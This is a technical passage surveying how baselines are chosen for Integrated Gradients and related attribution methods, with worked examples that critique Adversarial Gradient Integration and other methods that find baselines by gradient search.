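The weights also depend on the "neutral" value that the user chooses to replace masked pixels, although the method was supposed to make this choice less important. Tran and colleagues prove that their weighted average varies less than the equal-weighted one, but the proof assumes that the weights are inversely proportional to the variance of each baseline's attributions, which the definition of $D_\alpha$ does not ensure.

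### Baselines near the input

*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) restricts the distribution to baselines that the model treats much like the input. The reason is a property called weak dependence, which Srinivas and Fleuret proposed in 2019. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its input space divides into regions, and within each region the output is $w^\top x + b$ with fixed $w$ and $b$. Attributions depend weakly on the input if they depend on it only through the $w$ and $b$ of its region.

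IG lacks this property, as an example from Yang and colleagues shows. Let the output be $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. The inputs (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4) are in the same region, where the first feature has three times the weight of the second. With a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives attributions of (2.5, 3.5) for the first input and (10, 6) for the second. The ranking of the two features flips because the other region covers two thirds of the path from the baseline to (1.5, 1.5) but only a quarter of the path to (4, 4).

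Srinivas and Fleuret showed that an explanation with only one number per feature cannot, in general, satisfy both weak dependence and completeness. With a fixed baseline, weak dependence requires the attributions to stay constant as the input moves within a region, while completeness requires their sum to change with the output, which usually varies there. The two are compatible where the output is flat, or if the explanation has additional numbers beyond the one per feature. Srinivas and Fleuret's method, FullGrad, adds such numbers by also assigning part of the output to the network's biases.

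Yang and colleagues argue that choosing the baseline from the input's own region restores weak dependence. With the baseline (1.2, 1.2), IG gives both inputs an attribution ratio of 3 to 1. But within one region the IG attribution is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, which still depends on the input. If the baseline is (1.2, 1.4), the attributions for (1.5, 1.5) are 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1. Their proof omits the factor $x_i - x'_i$, but the formula they compute includes it. A nearby baseline usefully prevents the weights of other regions from affecting the attribution, but it does not reconcile the two properties.

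Finding the exact region of an input is impractical, so Local Path Integration approximates it. It runs the model on all the training images and groups their logits by k-means clustering, into nine neighbourhoods for the classifier VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34. It then divides each neighbourhood into smaller clusters and keeps the image closest to each centre, weighted by the size of its cluster. For a new photograph, it finds the matching neighbourhood and samples baselines from there. With 20 baselines each, Local Path Integration had an insertion score of 0.547 on ResNet-34, against 0.526 for Expected Gradients. The deletion scores were almost equal, at 0.257 and 0.259 respectively.

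With only seven neighbourhoods for 1,000 classes, images that count as "near" can still have different logits. Smaller neighbourhoods would create another problem. Images with nearly the same logits have nearly the same score, so the attributions would have little difference to divide. They would explain why the model gives this beagle a slightly higher score than other beagles.

### Starting from the prediction

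All the methods so far choose the baselines and accept whatever the model outputs for them. The alternative is to choose the output first and find a baseline that produces it. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* argues that an input can be uninformative to a person, relative to a dataset, or to the model, and that only the last matters for explaining a model. For example, a black picture is informative to a classifier trained to tell black pictures from white ones.

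The paper's rule is to choose the input with the highest entropy in the model's predicted probabilities,

$$x' = \arg\max_x H\big(p(x)\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c .$$

Entropy is greatest when all classes are equally probable. For the ten digits of MNIST, each digit then has a probability of 0.1, and the entropy is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. Gradient ascent on the pixels finds such an input. The search does not depend on the picture being explained, so one search per model is enough. A simpler version searches only uniformly grey images.

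On a fully connected MNIST network, this baseline averaged 0.321 in the paper's removal test, where higher is better. The next-best baselines that vary from pixel to pixel, including blur and the training average, scored 0.274. On a convolutional network it scored 0.511, slightly below blur at 0.517, and the uniform-grey version scored higher than both at 0.542. The test fills removed pixels from the maximum-entropy baseline and measures the change in entropy, which favours that baseline, so its loss to blur is stronger evidence than its win on the fully connected network.

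In 2020, Izzo and colleagues proposed a neutral baseline for Shapley values, a related way of dividing an output among features. They take the neutral value to be the threshold used to make decisions with the model. If a bank rejects applicants whose predicted risk is above some threshold, the baseline is an input whose predicted risk equals that threshold. For a single-layer network, they find this input by working backward from the output. With a threshold of 0.5 and a log-odds score of $w^\top x + b$, the baseline must satisfy $w^\top x = -b$. According to *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, the main limitation is that Izzo and colleagues offered no computationally practical algorithm for networks with several layers.

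The 2025 guidelines have a search that works for deeper networks with two classes. They define the best baseline as a point on the decision boundary, where both classes have a probability of 0.5, that lies within the range of the data and is closest to the input. Informed Baseline Search starts from a real example and repeatedly moves it towards a randomly chosen training example $t$ of the class that is currently losing:

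$$x' \leftarrow x' + |p(x') - 0.5|\; s\,(t - x') .$$

The factor $s$ shrinks over time to prevent endless loops. If the model gives one class a probability of 0.9 and $s$ is 1, the point moves 40 per cent of the way to $t$. The steps get smaller near the boundary, and the search stops when the probability is close enough to 0.5. The user runs the search many times and takes the nearest boundary point.

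Closeness matters because the straight line from a distant boundary point may cross the boundary again on its way to the input. The output is 0.5 at both places, so the stretch between them adds nothing to the total, but it can still add a positive amount to one feature and an equal negative amount to another. On simulated brain images with 5,290 features, 53 of which were informative, the nearest baseline gave only positive attributions, while a random one gave both signs. All the experiments use synthetic data. The conditions also conflict somewhat, because the boundary of an accurate classifier tends to lie where examples are rare.

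### The average prediction as neutral

Hentschel starts from a question: why does the model predict this value instead of a neutral one? He takes the neutral prediction to be the best guess someone could make knowing nothing about the case. For a regression this is the average outcome, and for a classifier it is the frequency of each class. If $f_0$ is the neutral prediction, his method averages IG over real inputs that receive it:

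$$A(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{IG}(X_0, x) \,\big|\, f(X_0) = f_0\big],$$

where $\mathrm{IG}(X_0, x)$ stands for the attributions of $x$ from the baseline $X_0$. These attributions sum to $f(x) - f_0$. For a classifier he uses logits, because they add up more naturally than probabilities.

Few observed inputs have a prediction of exactly $f_0$, so Hentschel weights each one by how close its prediction comes, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the average prediction neutral. This requires no gradient search, and every baseline is a real case. The average input can't be used instead, because its prediction can differ from the average prediction. If $f(x) = x^2$ and $x$ is −1 or 1 equally often, the average prediction is 1, but the prediction at the average input is 0. Hentschel also shows that Expected Gradients can have the right total and still divide it differently among the features.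 He makes a parallel argument for Shapley values in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (2026).

His neutral value can be far from a uniform or boundary prediction. Suppose 2 per cent of a bank's borrowers default and the model gives an applicant a 30 per cent risk. On the log-odds scale, 2 per cent is −3.89, 30 per cent is −0.85 and 50 per cent is 0. The attributions for default therefore sum to +3.04 with a baseline at the average risk, and to −0.85 with a baseline at the 50 per cent boundary. Either baseline could reasonably be called neutral, but the choice determines whether the applicant looks risky or safe. Izzo and colleagues would use the bank's cut-off, which might be neither 2 nor 50 per cent.

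### A path through predictions

In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) also aim for equal probabilities but do not begin with a baseline image. They plan a route from the current prediction to the uniform one, then alter the image so that the model's prediction follows that route.

The route comes from Fisher–Rao geometry, a standard way of measuring distance between probability distributions. Because probabilities sum to 1, their square roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1. The shortest route between two predictions is the arc between their points, and squaring the coordinates of any point on the arc gives probabilities again. The halfway point from (0.96, 0.04) to (0.5, 0.5) is about (0.78, 0.22), whereas averaging the probabilities gives (0.73, 0.27).

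The procedure divides this arc into waypoints. Starting from the original photograph, it changes the image in small steps, each bringing the prediction closer to the next waypoint. It limits how far the prediction and the pixels can move in one step. It then adds up the gradients of the class logit along the sequence of images. The last image serves as the baseline.

On ResNet-18, FRInGe scored 0.597 and IG 0.443 on a version of the insertion test that also measures how well the size of the attributions matches the change in the model's confidence. On the ordinary insertion test, which depends only on the order of the pixels, FRInGe scored 0.492 and IG 0.415, but Blur IG, which gradually blurs the picture, scored 0.563. Martino and Tschiatschek note that the test also used blurring to remove pixels, which may have favoured Blur IG.

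The final prediction may also fall short of the uniform target. Completeness holds, up to numerical error, for the last image the procedure reaches, even if the model's prediction for that image isn't uniform. Limiting how far the pixels move in each step usually makes the sum of the attributions more accurate, but it leaves the final prediction further from uniform, so Martino and Tschiatschek report the two errors separately.

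### One neutral output, many inputs

As the zero-output baselines for $x_1 x_2$ showed, fixing the output does not fix the input. The same is true even of a linear model. Let the log-odds be $2x_1 + x_2 - 4$ and the input (3, 2), where the log-odds are 4. All the baselines below have log-odds of 0, a probability of exactly 0.5:

| Baseline | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
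| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 2) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (0, 4) | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| (1.4, 1.2) | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

The second feature can count for the prediction, against it or not at all, depending on which neutral input is the baseline. Each method therefore needs a further rule for choosing among neutral inputs, based on what they look like or where they are in the input space. The maximum-entropy baseline depends on where the gradient ascent starts and stops.

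The 2025 guidelines choose the nearest point, which is (1.4, 1.2) in the table. This rule gives a single baseline and produces the positive attributions that the guidelines count in its favour. In a linear model, though, the attributions are positive by construction, because the shortest path to the boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight. Each attribution is therefore proportional to the square of the weight. Here the first feature gets 80 per cent of the attribution and the second 20 per cent for every input the model assigns to the positive class. A feature whose value counts against the prediction can never get a negative attribution, so the signs don't show which features support the prediction.

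Hentschel accepts that neutral inputs form a surface and averages over the part of it where real data lie. The question being asked determines which output counts as neutral, and each neutral input is weighted according to the data. For an auditor who needs to see a single baseline, Hentschel suggests the neutral input closest to the average of the data, but warns that the model may have seen no examples near it.

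This is the best of the replies, but it has the same weakness as other averages: opposed attributions can cancel. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and average zero, the mean of $x_1 x_2$ is zero, so (3, 0) and (−3, 0) are both neutral, and their attributions cancel. The method also needs enough nearly neutral cases. An accurate image classifier is confident about most photographs, so a mixture of them may be neutral only on average, and the result then comes close to Expected Gradients. Hentschel allows that other questions call for other reference distributions, so his argument settles the baseline only for people asking his question.

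Another problem is that a gradient search for a neutral output can, like an adversarial attack, change the prediction without visibly changing the photograph. To guard against this, Martino and Tschiatschek penalize both rough changes to the picture and roughness in the picture itself. Without these penalties, the images along the path became speckled and the heatmaps scored worse. The penalties are based on assumptions about what natural pictures look like, so other kinds of data would require different ones.

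## Adversarial Gradient Integration

*Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* (Pan, Li and Zhu, 2021) uses an adversarial attack to generate both the baseline and the integration path. The attack is a gradient search that changes the prediction without visibly changing the image, which would be a problem if the goal were a neutral baseline. The method takes the image where the attack ends as the baseline and integrates gradients along the path the attack took, so the user chooses neither.

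The Adversarial Gradient Integration paper criticizes both the baseline and the path used in Integrated Gradients. It asks why anyone should prefer a black image to white noise as the baseline if neither carries any signal. It also objects that the straight-line path is the shortest route between two arrays of pixels, whereas a network decides using the features in its last hidden layer. The paper aims for the shortest route among those features.

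Pan and colleagues first considered lowering the score of the true class by steepest descent and using whatever point the search reached as the baseline. Ideally the search would end where all classes have equal scores, which is also the target of the maximum-entropy baseline. But as the true class's score falls, the score of a single false class usually rises, and the search does not let them choose which one. They therefore choose the false class in advance and repeat the search for many false classes.

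### One comparison for each false class

The justification is a different view of classification. A model that labels a picture "koala" has also told it apart from a polecat, from toilet tissue and from 997 other ImageNet classes. Pan and colleagues propose to explain each of these discriminations and add up the results. Pan (2022), in *Interpretable Machine Learning and Applications*, his doctoral dissertation, describes the softmax as a bundle of two-class decisions. The formula for the probability of the true class $t$ supports him:

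$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \neq t} e^{-(z_t - z_i)}} .$$

The probability depends on the logits only through $z_t - z_i$, the lead of the true class over each false one.

To explain why the model chose the true class over class $i$, one needs an input that the model assigns to class $i$. Pan and colleagues use a targeted adversarial example, which they define as the closest altered input that the model assigns to that class. They argue that "the closest input with prediction $i$" is well defined once the model and the input are given, whereas "no signal" is vague. Others have adopted this argument, including *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024), which presents a later attack-based method. It is more accurate to say that Adversarial Gradient Integration computes one baseline for each false class than to call it baseline-free, as Wang and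 colleagues do.

For each false class $i$, steepest ascent on that class's score $f^i$ leads from the input to an adversarial example. The attributions $A^{(i)}$ come from applying an ordinary path method to the true class's score $f^t$ along the same route in reverse, from the adversarial example to the input. The method therefore needs two gradients at every point. The false class's gradient determines the direction of the next step, and the true class's gradient determines how much that step contributes to each feature's attribution.

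### The two algorithms

The first algorithm deals with one false class. It starts at the input with all attributions at zero and repeats three operations:

$$d = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x f^i(x)\big), \qquad A^{(i)} \leftarrow A^{(i)} - \nabla_x f^t(x) \odot d, \qquad x \leftarrow x + d .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means feature-by-feature multiplication. The first operation finds the direction that raises the false class's score, the second updates the attributions, and the third moves the image. The minus sign is needed because the search goes from the input to the adversarial example, while the integral goes from the adversarial example to the input. A pixel's attribution increases when the search changes the pixel in a direction that lowers the true class's score.

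The loop ends when class $i$ has the highest score, or after a maximum of $m$ steps. If a third class overtakes the true class before class $i$ has the highest score, the loop continues. If the loop reaches the step limit first, the algorithm returns the attributions gathered so far, even though the model does not classify the last image as class $i$.

Pan and colleagues use only the sign of each pixel's gradient, as projected gradient descent does, whereas true steepest ascent would move each pixel in proportion to its gradient. They do this because ordinary ascent can get stuck at a local maximum before it crosses the decision boundary. Their pseudocode leaves out the projection, so only the number of steps limits how far the image can move.

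Each step uses only the sign of the false-class gradient, so every pixel where that gradient is non-zero moves by exactly $\epsilon$. The size of a pixel's contribution is therefore $\epsilon$ times the size of the true class's gradient at that pixel, and the false class affects only whether the contribution is positive or negative. The contribution is not multiplied by the pixel's distance from black, so a dark pixel can contribute as much as a bright one. In one of the paper's examples, IG with a black baseline leaves out the body of an Indian elephant standing in shadow, while Adversarial Gradient Integration highlights it.

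In a model with two classes, the gradients of the two probabilities are exact opposites, so every contribution is positive or zero, even for a feature that counts against the prediction. Using the nearest boundary point as the baseline in a linear model has the same limitation.

The second algorithm draws $k$ false classes at random, runs the first algorithm for each and adds the attributions. It can use every false class when there are few, but ImageNet has 999 for each picture. Pan and colleagues argue that a sample is enough because the comparisons overlap. For example, largely the same features distinguish a Labrador from a cat and a shepherd dog from a cat. With 20 classes and at most 20 steps each, an explanation takes up to 800 gradients. This took about 15 seconds per picture on a GTX 1080 graphics card, and they estimate that it would take less than a second if the searches ran in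 parallel.

### A worked example

Take a model with two features and three classes, whose raw scores are

$$T = x_1 + x_2, \qquad A = 1.5 - x_1, \qquad B = 1.5 - x_2 .$$

At the input (1, 1) the scores are 2, 0.5 and 0.5, so the model predicts T. Let the step be 0.25.

The gradient of A is (−1, 0), so each step of the search towards A lowers $x_1$ by 0.25 and does not change $x_2$. The gradient of T is (1, 1), so each step adds 0.25 to the attribution of $x_1$.

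| Steps taken | Point | T | A | B | Attributions so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (0.75, 1) | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | (0.25, 0) |
| 2 | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) |
| 3 | (0.25, 1) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 | (0.75, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | (1, 0) |

After three steps, T and A are tied, and Pan and colleagues give no rule for ties. If a tie does not count as a win for A, the search takes a fourth step and class A alone gives (1, 0). The same steps in the other feature give (0, 1) for class B alone, and the sum over both classes is (1, 1).

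Completeness holds for each search. T falls from 2 at the input to 1 at each adversarial example, and each pair of attributions sums to this difference of 1. The match is exact because T is linear. For a curved score, the finite steps introduce an error, as they do in IG.

T's score minus A's is $2x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$, so the second feature helps the model choose T over A. But the result for class A gives this feature no credit, because A's score does not depend on it and the search therefore never changes it. An explanation of how the model distinguishes T from A should include both features.

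Depending on the stopping rule, a search that fails to reach its target class can contribute most of the total attribution. Suppose there is a fourth class, $C = 0.9 - 0.1x_1$. The search towards C lowers $x_1$, but this raises A ten times as fast as C, so C never has the highest score. With a limit of 20 steps, the search lowers $x_1$ to −4 and returns (5, 0), which makes the sum over the three false classes (6, 1). If the features were pixels confined to values between 0 and 1, the search would stall at $x_1 = 0$ and contribute (1, 0), for a sum of (2, 1).

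### Probabilities and raw scores

Pan and colleagues connect the true class to the false ones with an identity. The class probabilities sum to 1 everywhere, so their gradients sum to zero, and

$$\nabla_x f^t(x) = -\sum_{i \neq t} \nabla_x f^i(x) .$$

From this they conclude that, near the input, the true class's gradient and the false classes' gradients carry equivalent information. This follows if the scores are probabilities, which sum to 1, but logits have no fixed sum. In the three-class example, the raw scores happen to sum to 3 at every point, so their gradients sum to zero, but adding class C is enough to break this.

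*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) shows that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities and their gradients unchanged, but can change the gradients of the logits arbitrarily. Two training runs could therefore produce models with identical predictions but very different heatmaps when these are computed from logits. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier altered in this way. The heatmaps computed from logits became badly distorted, while those computed from probabilities stayed the same.

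For an attack-based method the damage is worse, because the altered gradients also steer the search. Add $2x_1$ to all three scores in the example:

$$T = 3x_1 + x_2, \qquad A = 1.5 + x_1, \qquad B = 1.5 + 2x_1 - x_2 .$$

The model's probabilities are unchanged for every input, but A's gradient is now (1, 0). The search towards A therefore raises $x_1$, moving further from the boundary with A at each step and never reaching it. Each step subtracts 0.75 from the attribution of $x_1$, so after 20 steps class A gives (−15, 0) instead of the previous (1, 0).

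Using probabilities removes this problem and changes the explanation. With the original scores, lowering $x_2$ raises the probability of A at the input, because it lowers T, which had most of the probability. The search towards A now lowers both features together, to (0.75, 0.75) and then to (0.5, 0.5), where all three classes tie, and finally lowers $x_1$ alone to (0.25, 0.5). The attributions, in units of probability, are about (0.26, 0.17). Class B gives (0.17, 0.26), so the sum is (0.43, 0.43), which is still equal for the two features. The comparison with A now gives both features nonzero attributions, as it should.

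Using probabilities has its own drawback, saturation. In a two-class model, the gradient of the probability contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at the decision boundary but only 0.001 when the model assigns one class a probability of 99.9 per cent. The early steps, close to the image being explained, therefore add very little, and most of the attribution comes from altered images near the boundary.

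### The sum and Integrated Gradients

The same identity leads Pan and colleagues to a claim about the summed result. They write that they assume

$$\sum_i \mathrm{AGI}_i \sim -\mathrm{IG},$$

with AGI as their abbreviation for the attributions from one false class. In words, explaining all the discriminations amounts to explaining the classification. They do not derive this, and the minus sign conflicts with their own definition. In the worked example, IG from the baseline (0, 0) assigns (1, 1) to the score T, and the summed adversarial attributions are also (1, 1), with the same sign.

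The minus sign would be correct if the method integrated each false class's own gradient along a single shared path, because the identity would then make those integrals add up to minus the integral of the true class's gradient. Adversarial Gradient Integration instead integrates the true class's gradient along a different path for each false class. Pan repeats the equation with the minus sign in his dissertation. The mistake does not affect the heatmaps, because the algorithm follows the definition.

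Even with the sign corrected, the assumption remains unproven, because the agreement in the example depends on the constants chosen. If A is $1.9 - x_1$ instead of $1.5 - x_1$, the search towards A stops one step earlier and the sum becomes (0.75, 1). IG from (0, 0) still gives (1, 1), because T has not changed. The totals also differ in scale. If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.95 at the input and 0.2 at each of 20 adversarial examples, the summed attributions add up to 20 × 0.75 = 15, whereas IG attributions can add up to at most 0.95.

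Dividing the sum by the number of classes makes it easier to interpret, because the result is an average over several baselines. This is much like Expected Gradients, except that the baselines are adversarial examples and the paths are curved. The division does not change how the pixels rank, so it makes no difference to a heatmap. Contributions from different false classes can still cancel, as they can in any average.

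There is a better argument for the discrimination view than the one in the paper. The softmax derivative that Lerma and Lucas work out can be rearranged as

$$\nabla_x p_t = p_t \sum_{i \neq t} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_i\big) .$$

The gradient of the true class's probability is a sum of contrasts with the false classes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the corresponding result for Grad-CAM, a method that builds heatmaps from a network's convolutional features. In both formulas, each contrast is weighted in proportion to the false class's probability, so a class with probability 0.02 gets a thousand times the weight of one with probability 0.00002. Adversarial Gradient Integration instead draws its false classes at random and weights them equally, regardless of their probability.

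### The path through feature space

The argument for the curved path starts from the features $\phi(x)$ in the last hidden layer. The logits are usually a linear function of these features, so the gradient of class $i$'s logit with respect to them is a constant vector $w$. When the gradient is constant, steepest ascent follows a straight line, which is the shortest route. Backpropagation converts that gradient into a gradient with respect to the pixels. Pan and colleagues conclude that ascending in the pixels traces the curve that corresponds to the straight line in the features.

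The last step is wrong. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the features, the matrix of their partial derivatives with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, the pixel gradient is $J^\top w$. A small step of size $\eta$ along it changes the features by

$$\Delta\phi \approx \eta\, J J^\top w ,$$

whereas the argument needs them to move along $w$. The two directions agree only if $w$ is an eigenvector of $JJ^\top$, and nothing in the training of a network makes it one. Moreover, $J$ changes from point to point, so the direction changes too.

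An example with two features shows the bend. Let $\phi = (x_1, x_2^2)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. The formula gives the direction $(1, 4x_2^2)$, which is $(1, 1)$ where $x_2 = 0.5$ and $(1, 4)$ where $x_2 = 1$. The algorithm's actual sign steps give $(1, 2x_2)$ instead, so the path also bends. If the scores are probabilities, as the identity requires, even the gradient with respect to the features is not constant, because it depends on the current probabilities of all the classes.

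Following a chosen route inside a network is possible but requires a correction at every step. In the small example, the pixels would have to move along $(1, 1/(2x_2))$. Martino and Tschiatschek use a route through the model's predictions and, for a similar purpose, solve a system of linear equations at each waypoint. The system contains a matrix that measures how strongly each pixel change affects the predicted probabilities. They accurately describe the trajectories of Adversarial Gradient Integration as simply steepest ascent in input space.

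Adversarial Gradient Integration is still a valid path method, but its path has lost its main justification. Pan and colleagues claim that it satisfies sensitivity, implementation invariance and completeness. These properties do follow from path integration, provided that "equal outputs" means equal scores for every class, not just the true one. The method may not keep the theoretical advantages of the straight-line path. Sign steps can raise a pixel's value and then lower it, so the method may lose the guarantee of non-decreasing positivity. Sarpong and Commey argue that Guided IG loses symmetry because its path depends on the gradient, although the paper that introduced Guided IG proves that it satisfies symmetry. In the worked example, T treats the two features alike, yet the attribution for class A gives all the credit to one. This does not strictly violate the symmetry axiom, because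 the features have different values at the adversarial example.

### The closest adversarial example

The argument for using adversarial examples was that they are well defined as the *closest* inputs with another prediction. However, the algorithm takes fixed steps to increase the false class's score and stops at the first point where that class scores highest, without searching for the closest such point.

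In the three-class example, the search towards A ends at (0, 1), a distance of 1 from the input. The nearest point on the boundary between T and A is (0.4, 0.7), at a distance of 0.67. The choice matters for the explanation. A straight path from (0.4, 0.7) assigns 0.6 to the first feature and 0.3 to the second, which matches their two-to-one share in T's lead over A. The search assigns 1 and 0. (A later method, Boundary-based Integrated Gradients, does aim for the closest adversarial example.)

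The steps in the paper's experiments were also large by the standards of adversarial attacks. By default, projected gradient descent in Torchattacks, a library of such attacks, uses steps of 2/255 (about 0.008) and limits the total change to any pixel to 8/255 (about 0.031), on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Pan and colleagues used steps of 0.05 without stating the pixel scale. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, a single step exceeds the library's limit on total change. If they first divided the pixels by their standard deviation, as is usual for ImageNet, a step is about 0.011 in brightness, which is closer to the library's default. In either case, 20 steps can take the image well beyond the nearest boundary point.

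So the baseline is reproducible, given the model and the settings, but it isn't the object that the definition describes.

### Scores on ImageNet

Pan and colleagues compared their method with IG from a black baseline and with the plain gradient at the input. They used 1,000 ImageNet test images and two classifiers, InceptionV3 and ResNet152, and varied the number of false classes from 1 to 20.

| Method | InceptionV3 insertion | InceptionV3 deletion | ResNet152 insertion | ResNet152 deletion |
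|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.294 | 0.032 | 0.262 | 0.030 |
| Plain gradient | 0.537 | 0.036 | 0.407 | 0.056 |
| Adversarial, 1 class | 0.408 | 0.043 | 0.405 | 0.044 |
| Adversarial, 5 classes | 0.503 | 0.043 | 0.475 | 0.052 |
| Adversarial, 10 classes | 0.532 | 0.046 | 0.489 | 0.056 |
| Adversarial, 20 classes | 0.561 | 0.048 | 0.503 | 0.060 |

With 20 classes, Adversarial Gradient Integration has the best insertion score on both networks. It beats IG by a large margin, and the plain gradient by 0.096 on ResNet152 but only 0.024 on InceptionV3, where it needs more than 10 classes to score higher than the plain gradient. It is not surprising that these two methods score closely, since each step of Adversarial Gradient Integration adds or subtracts the size of the plain gradient.

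On deletion, where lower is better, AGI has the worst score of the three methods on both networks, and on ResNet152 its score is twice that of IG. Pan and colleagues reply that all the deletion scores are small, and that very small scores are less meaningful because removing a few pixels can act like an adversarial attack. This is a fair caution about differences of a few thousandths, but it does not explain why deletion gets steadily worse as they add classes, from 0.044 to 0.060 on ResNet152, while insertion improves. If we subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, as Kim and colleagues do in DiffID, AGI still ranks first, with 0.513 on InceptionV3 against 0.501 for the plain gradient and 0.262 for IG.

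The large margin over IG partly reflects the choice of a black baseline. Kim and colleagues found that a blurred baseline nearly doubled IG's DiffID on a smaller network. Pan and colleagues compared their method only with black-baseline IG, so their table cannot show how much an adversarial example improves on a good conventional baseline.

They conclude that the results converge as the number of classes grows. On InceptionV3, each additional class adds about 0.014 to the insertion score up to the tenth class, and about 0.003 from the tenth to the twentieth. The last ten classes still add 0.029 in total, more than the margin over the plain gradient.

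Their explanation is that much of the same evidence distinguishes the true class from different false classes, so a few false classes can represent the rest. The gain could instead come from averaging. Each search passes through its own series of noisy gradients, and adding the results of 20 searches smooths the heatmap, as averaging over noisy copies of the input does in SmoothGrad. Running 20 slightly perturbed searches towards a single false class could separate the two explanations. If the insertion score rose just as much, the variety of classes would not be the reason.

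### The straight-path comparison

To test the curved path, Pan and colleagues kept the adversarial examples but integrated along straight lines. The resulting heatmap was sparser, with high values scattered over the picture instead of concentrated on the object. They take this as evidence that an unsuitable path causes sparse heatmaps.

The comparison is useful because it changes the path while holding the baseline fixed. But it consists of example heatmaps with no insertion or deletion scores, so it does not measure how much of the improvement over IG comes from the baseline and how much from the path.

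Sign steps also offer a simpler explanation than distance in feature space. Suppose the search raises a pixel for five steps and lowers it for the next five. The pixel has the same value in the adversarial example as in the input, so it gets no credit along the straight line. Along the search path, all ten steps contribute to its credit, and these contributions cancel only if the gradient is the same on the way up and on the way down. A path that reverses direction in this way therefore tends to spread credit over more pixels, whatever route it takes through feature space.

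Processing also affects how the heatmaps look. For every method, Pan and colleagues raised attributions below the 80th percentile to that value, capped those above the 99th, and rescaled the rest. As a result, four fifths of the pixels appear as uniform background, including most or all of those with negative attributions.

### The koala and the randomisation checks

If the discrimination view is right, different false classes should produce different heatmaps. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a koala on a tree. Only the koala's body stands out when the false class is toilet tissue, but part of the trunk also stands out when the false class is polecat. They suggest that the trunk helps distinguish the two animals because koalas live in trees and polecats don't.

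The method's most attractive feature is that a user can ask why the model chose "koala" over a named alternative and get an answer specific to that question, which no fixed baseline offers. The proposed reason is a guess, however. Toilet tissue isn't usually found in trees either, so the trunk should also count against it, unless the koala's body is already enough to rule it out. A direct test would be to cover the trunk and measure whether the score for "polecat" rises more than the score for "toilet tissue".

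The standard procedure also loses most of this benefit. It adds 20 comparisons into one heatmap, and a random draw of 20 from 999 false classes includes the polecat only 2 per cent of the time. ImageNet contains more than a hundred breeds of dog, so the draw is more likely to compare the koala with a terrier. Pan and colleagues mention selecting the classes by meaning, which they expect would require fewer classes, but they kept the random draw because its results were already promising.

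Finally, they ran two checks devised by Adebayo and colleagues to catch methods that merely trace edges. The first replaces the model's learned parameters with random ones, and the second randomises the labels. A heatmap that depends on what the model has learned should change in both cases. The heatmaps from Adversarial Gradient Integration changed markedly in both, while those from Guided Backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients back through the network, failed the label check. The only published evidence is one example image. Passing these checks rules out an explanation that ignores the model, but a heatmap can change with the model and still attribute the prediction to the wrong pixels.

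Pan was more critical of the approach a year later in his dissertation. He writes that neither IG nor Adversarial Gradient Integration has a unique path, that different paths give conflicting attributions, and that integrating along a path can add noise whether a person chose the baseline or an attack generated it. His next method, Negative Flux Aggregation, combines gradients from points on a small sphere around the input instead of using a baseline and a path. The user has to choose the sphere's radius.

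## Other baselines found by gradient search

Adversarial Gradient Integration raises the score of a chosen false class and integrates along the path the search takes. Later methods change different parts of this procedure. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients searches for the closest adversarial example and integrates along a straight path, as in the original Integrated Gradients. MFABA and AttEXplore keep the curved path but use different attacks. IG² changes the image so that the network's internal representation of it moves towards that of a real example from another class. The unlearning method of Choi and colleagues is only meant to lower the model's confidence.

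### The nearest point on the boundary

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, start with a linear classifier that separates two classes by the sign of $w^\top x + b$. Its decision boundary is flat, and $w$ is the boundary's normal, meaning it is perpendicular to the boundary. They argue that only the normal faithfully explains how the model separates the classes, even though moving the input in many other directions also raises the score.

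The boundary of a ReLU network consists of many flat pieces, and the gradient at the input depends only on the linear region that contains the input. If the nearest piece is in another region, the gradient may instead be normal to the extension of a different piece, where the network has no boundary. Wang and colleagues prove that if the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance around the input, it differs from the normal at the nearest boundary point by at most $\lambda$ times the distance to that point.

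In their view, IG with a black baseline has a related problem: the line starts far from the input and passes through regions whose boundaries may have little to do with this prediction. Boundary-based IG therefore uses the nearest adversarial example as its baseline, meaning the closest input that the model assigns to any other class. IG weights each linear region's gradient by the length of the line inside that region. Using only the gradient at the boundary point would be simpler, but it describes just one piece of the boundary, and even a small network has many pieces near any input.

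The proof uses the gradient of the predicted class's score at the boundary point as the boundary's normal. This is correct when a single score separates two classes. With several logits, however, classes $c$ and $j$ meet where $z_c = z_j$, and the normal there is $\nabla z_c - \nabla z_j$. In the earlier three-class example, T has the gradient (1, 1), but its boundary with A is the line $2x_1 + x_2 = 1.5$, whose normal is (2, 1). Boundary-based IG still splits the attribution two to one, giving 0.6 and 0.3, because the line from the nearest boundary point to the input is perpendicular to the boundary. The ratio therefore comes from the factor $x_i - x'_i$ rather than from the gradient.

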